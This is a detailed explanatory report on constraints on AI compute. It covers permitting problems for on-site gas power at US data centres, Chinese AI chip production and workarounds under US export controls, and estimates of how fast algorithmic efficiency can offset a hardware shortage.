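Gas generators emit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs. In the United States, a plant of simple gas turbines that could emit 250 tons or more a year faces a full review that can add years to a project. At a fairly clean 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plant reaches that limit at about 259 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would emit nearly four times the limit.

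Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how this can disrupt a schedule. Its developer divided the turbines between two plants and proposed to keep each just below the limit. One plant could have emitted 521 tons a year, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.9 tons. State officials ruled that they couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

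The delays continued under the new design. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the permit process, and the gas pipeline missed its contractual start date. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

Other projects have met similar resistance. In New Jersey, Nebius planned a gas plant to supply a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, but struggled to get an air permit and chose fuel cells instead. Mississippi let xAI run turbines for up to a year without an air permit by classing them as temporary, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In Virginia, people living a few hundred feet from a data centre's turbines compare the noise to jet engines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Ohio, by contrast, has a 45-day approval process for on-site plants that requires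 no public notice or hearing.

The substitutes also increase carbon emissions. A simple gas turbine burns 50 to 80 percent more fuel than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same amount of electricity. Martos finds that simple turbines and engines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centres, compared with 17 percent of other gas projects worldwide.

### How much is actually running

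Estimates of planned capacity vary widely because researchers count different things. The table adds a count by the research firm BloombergNEF, reported in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

| Source | Planned or ordered | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March 2026, worldwide | 114 GW planned | 2 GW running |
| Thomas, mid-2026, US | About 90 GW planned | 2 GW running |
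| Martos, August 2026, US | 189 GW planned | 16.9 GW under construction |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | 75 GW in firm orders | Enough for about 3 GW of US servers by year-end |

Only about 30 percent of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation, according to a report quoted in Human Progress's *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, about 57 gigawatts of Martos's total would reach operation. Data-centre developers have more money than most power companies, which might improve their odds, but more than half of their projects have no named supplier for turbines or engines.

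Thomas expects on-site capacity to reach 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects run late. That range should narrow over the next year.

### Whether on-site power escapes the shortage

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that overcoming the limits of the big turbine makers had been "far easier than many had feared." They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They all work with SemiAnalysis, which sells its energy data to investors, developers and utilities, according to its *Energy Model*. The firm benefits when customers think on-site power is important, but it would lose customers if its forecasts proved badly wrong.

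The evidence so far supports their claim about orders better than their forecast of working plants. They expect annual data-centre additions to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. If additions grow at a steady percentage rate, they will reach about 42 gigawatts in 2028. To power half of that on site, developers would have to start up about 21 gigawatts in one year, more than Thomas thinks possible in total by the end of 2027.

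The American research institute RAND is more cautious. Its *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines whether supply problems could hold back power for AI by 2030. RAND listed 220 components and scored the critical ones on measures such as how few suppliers they have and how much imports fluctuate. It found that off-grid plants need many of the same vulnerable parts as grid-connected ones, so a data centre that goes off-grid can avoid the connection queue and still face an equipment shortage.

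In RAND's scenarios, disruptions to supplies of key generating equipment would reduce the available capacity of grid-connected plants by 7 to 31 percent by 2030, compared with a case without further delays. For on-site systems, the researchers modelled disruptions to battery supplies, which would reduce available capacity by about 8 percent. These scenarios illustrate what could go wrong, so they don't contradict a forecast that assumes normal deliveries. The scores also rely heavily on trade data, which are a better measure of dependence on foreign suppliers than of whether a developer can get an engine next year.

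The two views are closer on electrical equipment. Holbrook and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, think the constraint on on-site power is shifting from generators to transformers and switchgear, which data centres need whatever their power source. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that transformers and substations, as well as generators, can take years to arrive, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026). Bazilian and Baker, in *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, describe two new data centres in Silicon Valley that can't start operating because the equipment to supply them with electricity isn't available.

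## Chinese AI computing under export controls

American developers who can't get a gas turbine can usually buy another kind of generator. Chinese AI companies have had to replace components that foreign firms make in volume but may not legally sell to them. Because the limit is legal and not physical, they have been able to stockpile parts before a ban took effect, smuggle them in afterwards, and rent computers in other countries. Chinese manufacturers have also developed substitutes.

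### What the rules barred

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the licence ASML needs to export EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | The United States bars powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | The United States extends the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with it |
| December 2024 | The United States bars HBM |
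| April 2025 | The United States stops sales of Nvidia's H20 |
| January 2026 | The United States begins to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts overseas data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers |

The 2022 rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia complied by slowing the links, so the H800 could still calculate about as fast as the H100. After the 2023 rule tightened the limits on arithmetic speed, Nvidia sold the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) banned HBM exports to China and gave exporters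 until 31 December 2024 to comply.

The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits each chip's sales in China to half its sales in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow up to a million chips into China, but the Chinese government had its own reasons to keep them out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

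Chinese companies had been able to get around the ban legally by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. The November rule closes that route. Overseas data centres now have to identify their users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), and selling chips to five countries where diversion is common requires additional licences.

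### Seven-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). It used multiple patterning on older machines. Its latest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* compares this with 108 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers. But the newer TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density until at least 2030.

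SMIC doesn't publish its yields. A Korean news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put its 5-nanometre yield at around 30 percent and its prices 50 percent above TSMC's, but this is weak evidence. The effect of defects on large dies is easier to calculate. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, then

share of working dies = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, the formula gives 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18 percent for one of 665. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 used the larger size, and its successor uses the smaller one. On these assumptions the change doubles the amount of working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei made it.

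Estimates of SMIC's volume differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who put China's output of such wafers below 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

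Even the lower figure may be enough for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with two logic dies in each. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and if 35 percent work, it yields about 50. If all the chips used dies of that size, Huawei would need about 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. Some of SMIC's capacity must also go to phone chips and other Chinese designers, but the supply of logic dies doesn't appear to limit Huawei's output.

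### Weaker chips in larger systems

Huawei compensates for its weaker silicon by using more of it. The Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, joins two logic dies in one package and reaches about three-quarters of the H100's 16-bit speed. Much of that silicon came from abroad. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies by getting around the export controls, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs (The Decoder, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean HBM.

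Huawei then connects 384 of these chips into a system called CloudMatrix 384. Copper cables can carry very fast signals only a couple of metres, so Nvidia keeps the 72 GPUs of its GB200 NVL72 in one rack. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it sends signals between them as light. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second to any other chip in the system. An Nvidia GPU can send 900 within its rack but only 100 outside it.

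The table compares the two systems, using estimates that SemiAnalysis published in 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10^15 | 180 × 10^15 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 560 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster, but it needs 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China can afford the extra electricity more easily than it can replace EUV lithography. Electricity accounts for about 7 percent of the hourly cost of an H100, so using 2.3 times as much would raise that cost by only about 9 percent.

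The system also uses twice as much HBM per operation as Nvidia's, and HBM is much scarcer in China than electricity. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an analyst who puts the system's price at $8 million, which is out of reach for smaller Chinese developers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computers alone. The 100-megawatt Rubin site that Nvidia uses as an example would match about 162,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which is twice the computing power for less than 60 percent of the electricity.

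Huawei plans even larger systems, including the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is due in late 2026 and will connect up to 8,192 chips. These chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Chips in the same rack have the best connections, while data for distant chips crosses shared links that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement fairly well because they can spread their experts over many chips and send small messages between them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to run DeepSeek's models this way on the existing system. Training also depends on Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

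### HBM becomes the limit

Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the ban took effect, including about 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024. That would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if no stacks were wasted, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei is getting its memory in 2026. The amounts are uncertain, particularly for smuggled HBM.

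| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Most of it would come from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and reports on its progress conflict. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that CXMT delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry insiders who thought that unlikely because the memory was still in testing. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has begun making small amounts of the newer HBM3E and plans to expand production in 2027. All three accounts fit with low output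 in 2026, so even 240,000 chips may be optimistic.

Huawei presents the memory in its 950 series as its own, but TrendForce notes that the company hasn't disclosed who makes it or how. Epoch AI infers from a picture of the 950PR that the chip's memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM and is probably closer to LPDDR. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but only half the bandwidth. Huawei sells it for prefill, the same job Nvidia had intended for the Rubin CPX before dropping that chip from its roadmap. The 950PR would make up half of Huawei's output.

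The 950PR can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 1.6 terabytes per second, which puts its ridge point at 1,250 operations per byte, below the Rubin GPU's 1,600. Its memory is slower than Rubin's, but so is its arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is no more of a bottleneck for the 950PR than for Rubin.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips would together have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

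The reason for the gap would change over that period. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the HBM ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 and the ratio of computation per gigabyte to rise to nine. More memory would then help Huawei less than it would now, unless the company also makes better chips.

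Huawei's answer is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two stacked logic dies. Huawei is starting with phone chips because they are small and run cool. If 70 percent of the phone dies work and the factory stacks them without testing first, both dies work in about half of the stacks. For AI dies of 800 square millimetres, the same calculation gives working pairs in only 1 to 2 percent of stacks. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030.

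### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The main problem was the bandwidth between GPUs in the same server, which is 400 gigabytes per second for the H800 and 900 for the H100. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to slow links because every layer sends each token to experts on several GPUs.

DeepSeek dealt with slow communication between GPUs partly by limiting how many servers each token is sent to. Each layer of V3 has 256 experts and uses eight for each token, but those eight can be on no more than four servers. The token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server, then reaches the experts there over the faster internal links. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that the GPUs calculate with one batch of data while another is in transit, and it set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for moving data.

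Most of the matrix multiplications in DeepSeek's training used 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale so that a few unusually large values would not reduce the precision of the rest. In its tests, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to

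6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The complete run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the cluster. The main stage took 2.664 million of those hours, which implies that each GPU averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak.

Meta spent about 31 million GPU-hours training Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for a similar amount of text. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, so DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design can account for most of its saving in GPU-hours. American companies also had good reason to use that design and 8-bit training, so the clearest responses to export controls are the methods that reduce or hide communication between GPUs.

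### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $5.6 million cost that made V3 famous is DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. The 2,048 GPUs alone would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers for all its work.

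A company that already knew exactly what to do could have repeated DeepSeek's final training run for about $5.6 million. That figure is a reasonable measure of the run's efficiency, but it doesn't reliably indicate what a company without DeepSeek's experience and hardware would need to spend.

### What DeepSeek's 2026 models run on

DeepSeek's newer models run on Huawei chips, but it is less clear how far these chips can replace Nvidia's in training. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR supports inference for DeepSeek's V4. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Global Times) adds that open-source software supports V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Inference is easier to move between chips than training, because a failure during training can hold up thousands of chips at once.

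DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. American officials have since accused DeepSeek of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it can't legally import. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns that suggest training on Blackwell. The study can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

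DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the training succeeds mainly on Huawei hardware, it would be much stronger evidence than V4 that Chinese chips can handle training at this scale. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

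### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated China's total AI computing power by adding up chips from each source. It counted them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

| Source | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
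| Rented in other countries | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

A colleague's estimate of demand, based on the models China trains and runs, was also 2.8 million, although ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong and match by chance. Smuggling is one of the least certain parts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

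ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the world's supply, which it puts at 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI finds that since 2022 about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 percent, about seven times as much, in the United States. The Chinese shares differ mainly because Epoch AI counts chips by location, while ChinaTalk includes chips rented abroad. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or 9 percent.

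A Chinese official's speech provides a rough check. The official put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out. If these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in Chinese statistics, that is the capacity of about 1.6 million H100s.

Measuring chips by arithmetic speed understates what China can do with the H20. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s by that measure. But ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models, where memory bandwidth matters more.

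The November 2026 rule threatens Chinese firms' access to chips abroad, the largest source of computing that ChinaTalk identified. IFP, an American think tank, had projected that this access would grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. According to The Straits Times, Tencent and Alibaba have warned that the rule could delay models or reduce expansion. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent chips through local firms in Europe and the United States, so they may keep some of this access.

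### Do controls speed up substitution or hold back capacity?

Jordamøn argues that every round of restrictions taught Chinese planners not to depend on American chips. China launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, and local governments began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), economist Haishi Li calls the controls "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who now have the whole Chinese market. Jensen Huang has argued that China should remain reliant on American technology.

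Some of this substitution would have happened anyway. CXMT was founded in 2016, six years before the first broad chip controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says Chinese leaders have sought an independent chip industry for decades. But without the controls, Chinese AI companies would have had less reason to put up with Huawei's software. Developers still tell Paul Triolo, a consultant Pak interviewed, that they prefer Nvidia chips.

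The case that controls hold capacity down is stronger for the present. Huawei can already sell more chips than it can make. TrendForce cites an increase in the 950PR's price from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and some buyers face waits of over a year. DeepSeek has limited how long a document its chatbot will read to free more of its chips for training, and Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, suspended new subscriptions in July. Not all of this shortage is due to the controls, since HBM is scarce everywhere.

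The export controls have different effects, though both sides tend to discuss them as one policy. Banning Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while banning EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. As long as Huawei sells everything it produces, extra demand can raise its prices but does little to increase its output. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

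The Chinese government seems willing to give up some computing capacity now to protect demand for domestic chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Keeping them out also gives Chinese engineers more reason to fix problems in Huawei's software, which could make each domestic chip more useful later.

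Weak equipment controls have helped Chinese suppliers grow. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that foreign toolmakers have kept selling China large quantities of highly capable equipment that the bans don't cover. Congress is considering a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China increases the number of wafers it uses for HBM eighteenfold by 2030, and Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's expected output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

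## Whether better algorithms can replace missing hardware

A developer who can't get enough chips may be able to train an equally good model with less computation, as DeepSeek did with V3. But one model is little evidence of how fast such savings accumulate, or whether they would continue if the supply of compute stopped growing. Estimates of the rate differ about twentyfold, and some of the measured savings may depend on growing compute.

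### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It is hard to observe because newer models usually combine better algorithms with more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two statistically. For 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they collected the size, the amount of training text and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They then fitted the equation

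loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^a + B / (D × e^(ht))^b.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The fit determines the constants A, B, a and b, as well as g and h, the yearly rates at which each parameter and each token becomes more useful. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls at the rate g + h.

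"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using its preferred statistical model, that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold saving each year. Pooling the paper's ten best statistical models and extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of around 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The paper doesn't report directly observing a saving that large, and its method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

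A simpler method is to find the least compute that had achieved a given score by each date and draw a line through the points. With few points, the slope depends heavily on chance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the compute and performed similarly. If that rate held for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, averages the slopes for many levels of capability and gets a 60-fold improvement per year, while the median slope is 16-fold.

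Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and co-led the 2024 study, now guesses that algorithms improve about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that can reason through problems. Ho also concedes that the 2024 study was weakened by assuming that all developers had equally good algorithms at any one time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. The assumption is clearly wrong, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

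Running models has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold saving. They started with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested changes such as newer activation functions, normalisation methods and optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's weights during training). Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings, including one from a change of architecture, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes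 together saved only 7.9-fold.

Larger gains appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters in two designs. The LSTM, the older design, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, on which current language models are based, compares tokens directly through attention. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the rest fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

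factor saved by the Transformer ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28,

where C is now the compute the LSTM needs. Each tenfold increase in compute almost doubles the factor saved. By contrast, a Transformer without most of the later improvements had nearly the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements are worth about the same at any scale.

Developers also gained by dividing their compute differently between model size and training text. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the model and the text should each grow about tenfold. The old rule wasted little compute at the scale of the original tests, but the waste grew as models got larger.

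For a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 3,360-fold compute saving over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of the saving comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains both depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold.

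The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes would change the total gain a lot. If the gap between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain would be about 485 or 36,000, respectively. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in both cases, so the importance of scale is better established than the size of the gain.

These experiments didn't test better training text, which Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) considers the main source of improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports this at small scale, with experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP that combined different public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 15-fold,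 well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. Large models can absorb poor text more easily, so careful selection may help them less.

### If compute stopped growing

If the supply of compute were fixed, developers would keep the efficiency gains they already had, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that share one design and get more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year without any new invention, but it would stop rising if their compute stopped growing.

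The table converts four estimates into the time algorithms would need to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Years to make up a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess with post-training | 10-fold | 1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part only | 1.09-fold | 26 |

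The estimates of 10-fold and 2.7-fold are too optimistic for this purpose if past savings depended on growing compute. The 1.57-fold figure compares models at equal compute, but the models were tiny. The 1.09-fold figure is probably too pessimistic, since it leaves out better data, post-training and any new architecture. Ho points out that models improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute. A new architecture could also bring large savings suddenly. Matching the Transformer's 352-fold saving would take over 60 years at 1.09-fold a year.

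### Fewer bits per number

None of these training estimates directly measures the gain from low-precision arithmetic, because a 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation both count as one FLOP. To get this gain, chip designers must build circuits for shorter numbers, and model developers must find training methods that tolerate the rounding.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that gives its digits. The 16-bit format most common in AI training has eight significant binary digits, the usual 8-bit format has four, and the 4-bit format has two. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the area of a 16-bit one, though other circuits shrink less. Nvidia's Rubin performs 12.5 times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16.

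Much of the recent improvement in chips comes from using numbers with fewer bits. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 H100s from 2022, at 1.4 kilowatts each. The same site filled with Rubin GPUs in 2026 would perform 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second. If each chip uses its shortest floating-point format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, the increase is 14-fold. These are peak speeds, and the 4-bit figure is for running models, not training them.

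Short number formats are harder to use for training than for running a model, because training changes the weights in tiny steps. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 1/128, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates and use shorter numbers for the matrix multiplications.

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Its largest value is 12 times its smallest nonzero one, compared with about 230,000 times for the usual 8-bit format. Values in training span far more than a factor of 12, so each small block of numbers needs its own scale factor, as in DeepSeek's 8-bit training of V3. Rounding to the nearest value also causes errors that can build up in one direction. If the hardware instead rounds randomly, taking 1.2 up to 1.5 in 40 percent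 of cases and down to 1 in the rest, the results average 1.2.

In 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit precision, with accuracy comparable to that of an 8-bit run. Nvidia kept some sensitive layers at higher precision.

Number formats have little room to shrink below 4 bits. If 16 four-bit numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, each takes up 4.5 bits in total. Reducing the numbers to a single bit would bring that to 1.5, so memory traffic could fall by at most another factor of three. Arithmetic could speed up by more, but a chip designer can make each reduction only once.

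### Whether researchers can replace research compute

Better algorithms come from people who have ideas and computers that test them. If more researchers could make up for fewer tests, a chip shortage need not slow algorithmic progress much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, which implies

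ln(K / H) = constant + s × ln(w / r).

If research compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company keeps the same amount of compute per employee when the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is zero, and uses about 380 times as much when it is 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu got the high estimate, 2.58, when they measured research compute in FLOP, and the estimate of about zero when they measured it in experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. Both results reflect the fact that compute took a growing share of spending. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, which suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a full-size experiment rose relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, so people were probably a poor replacement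 for them.

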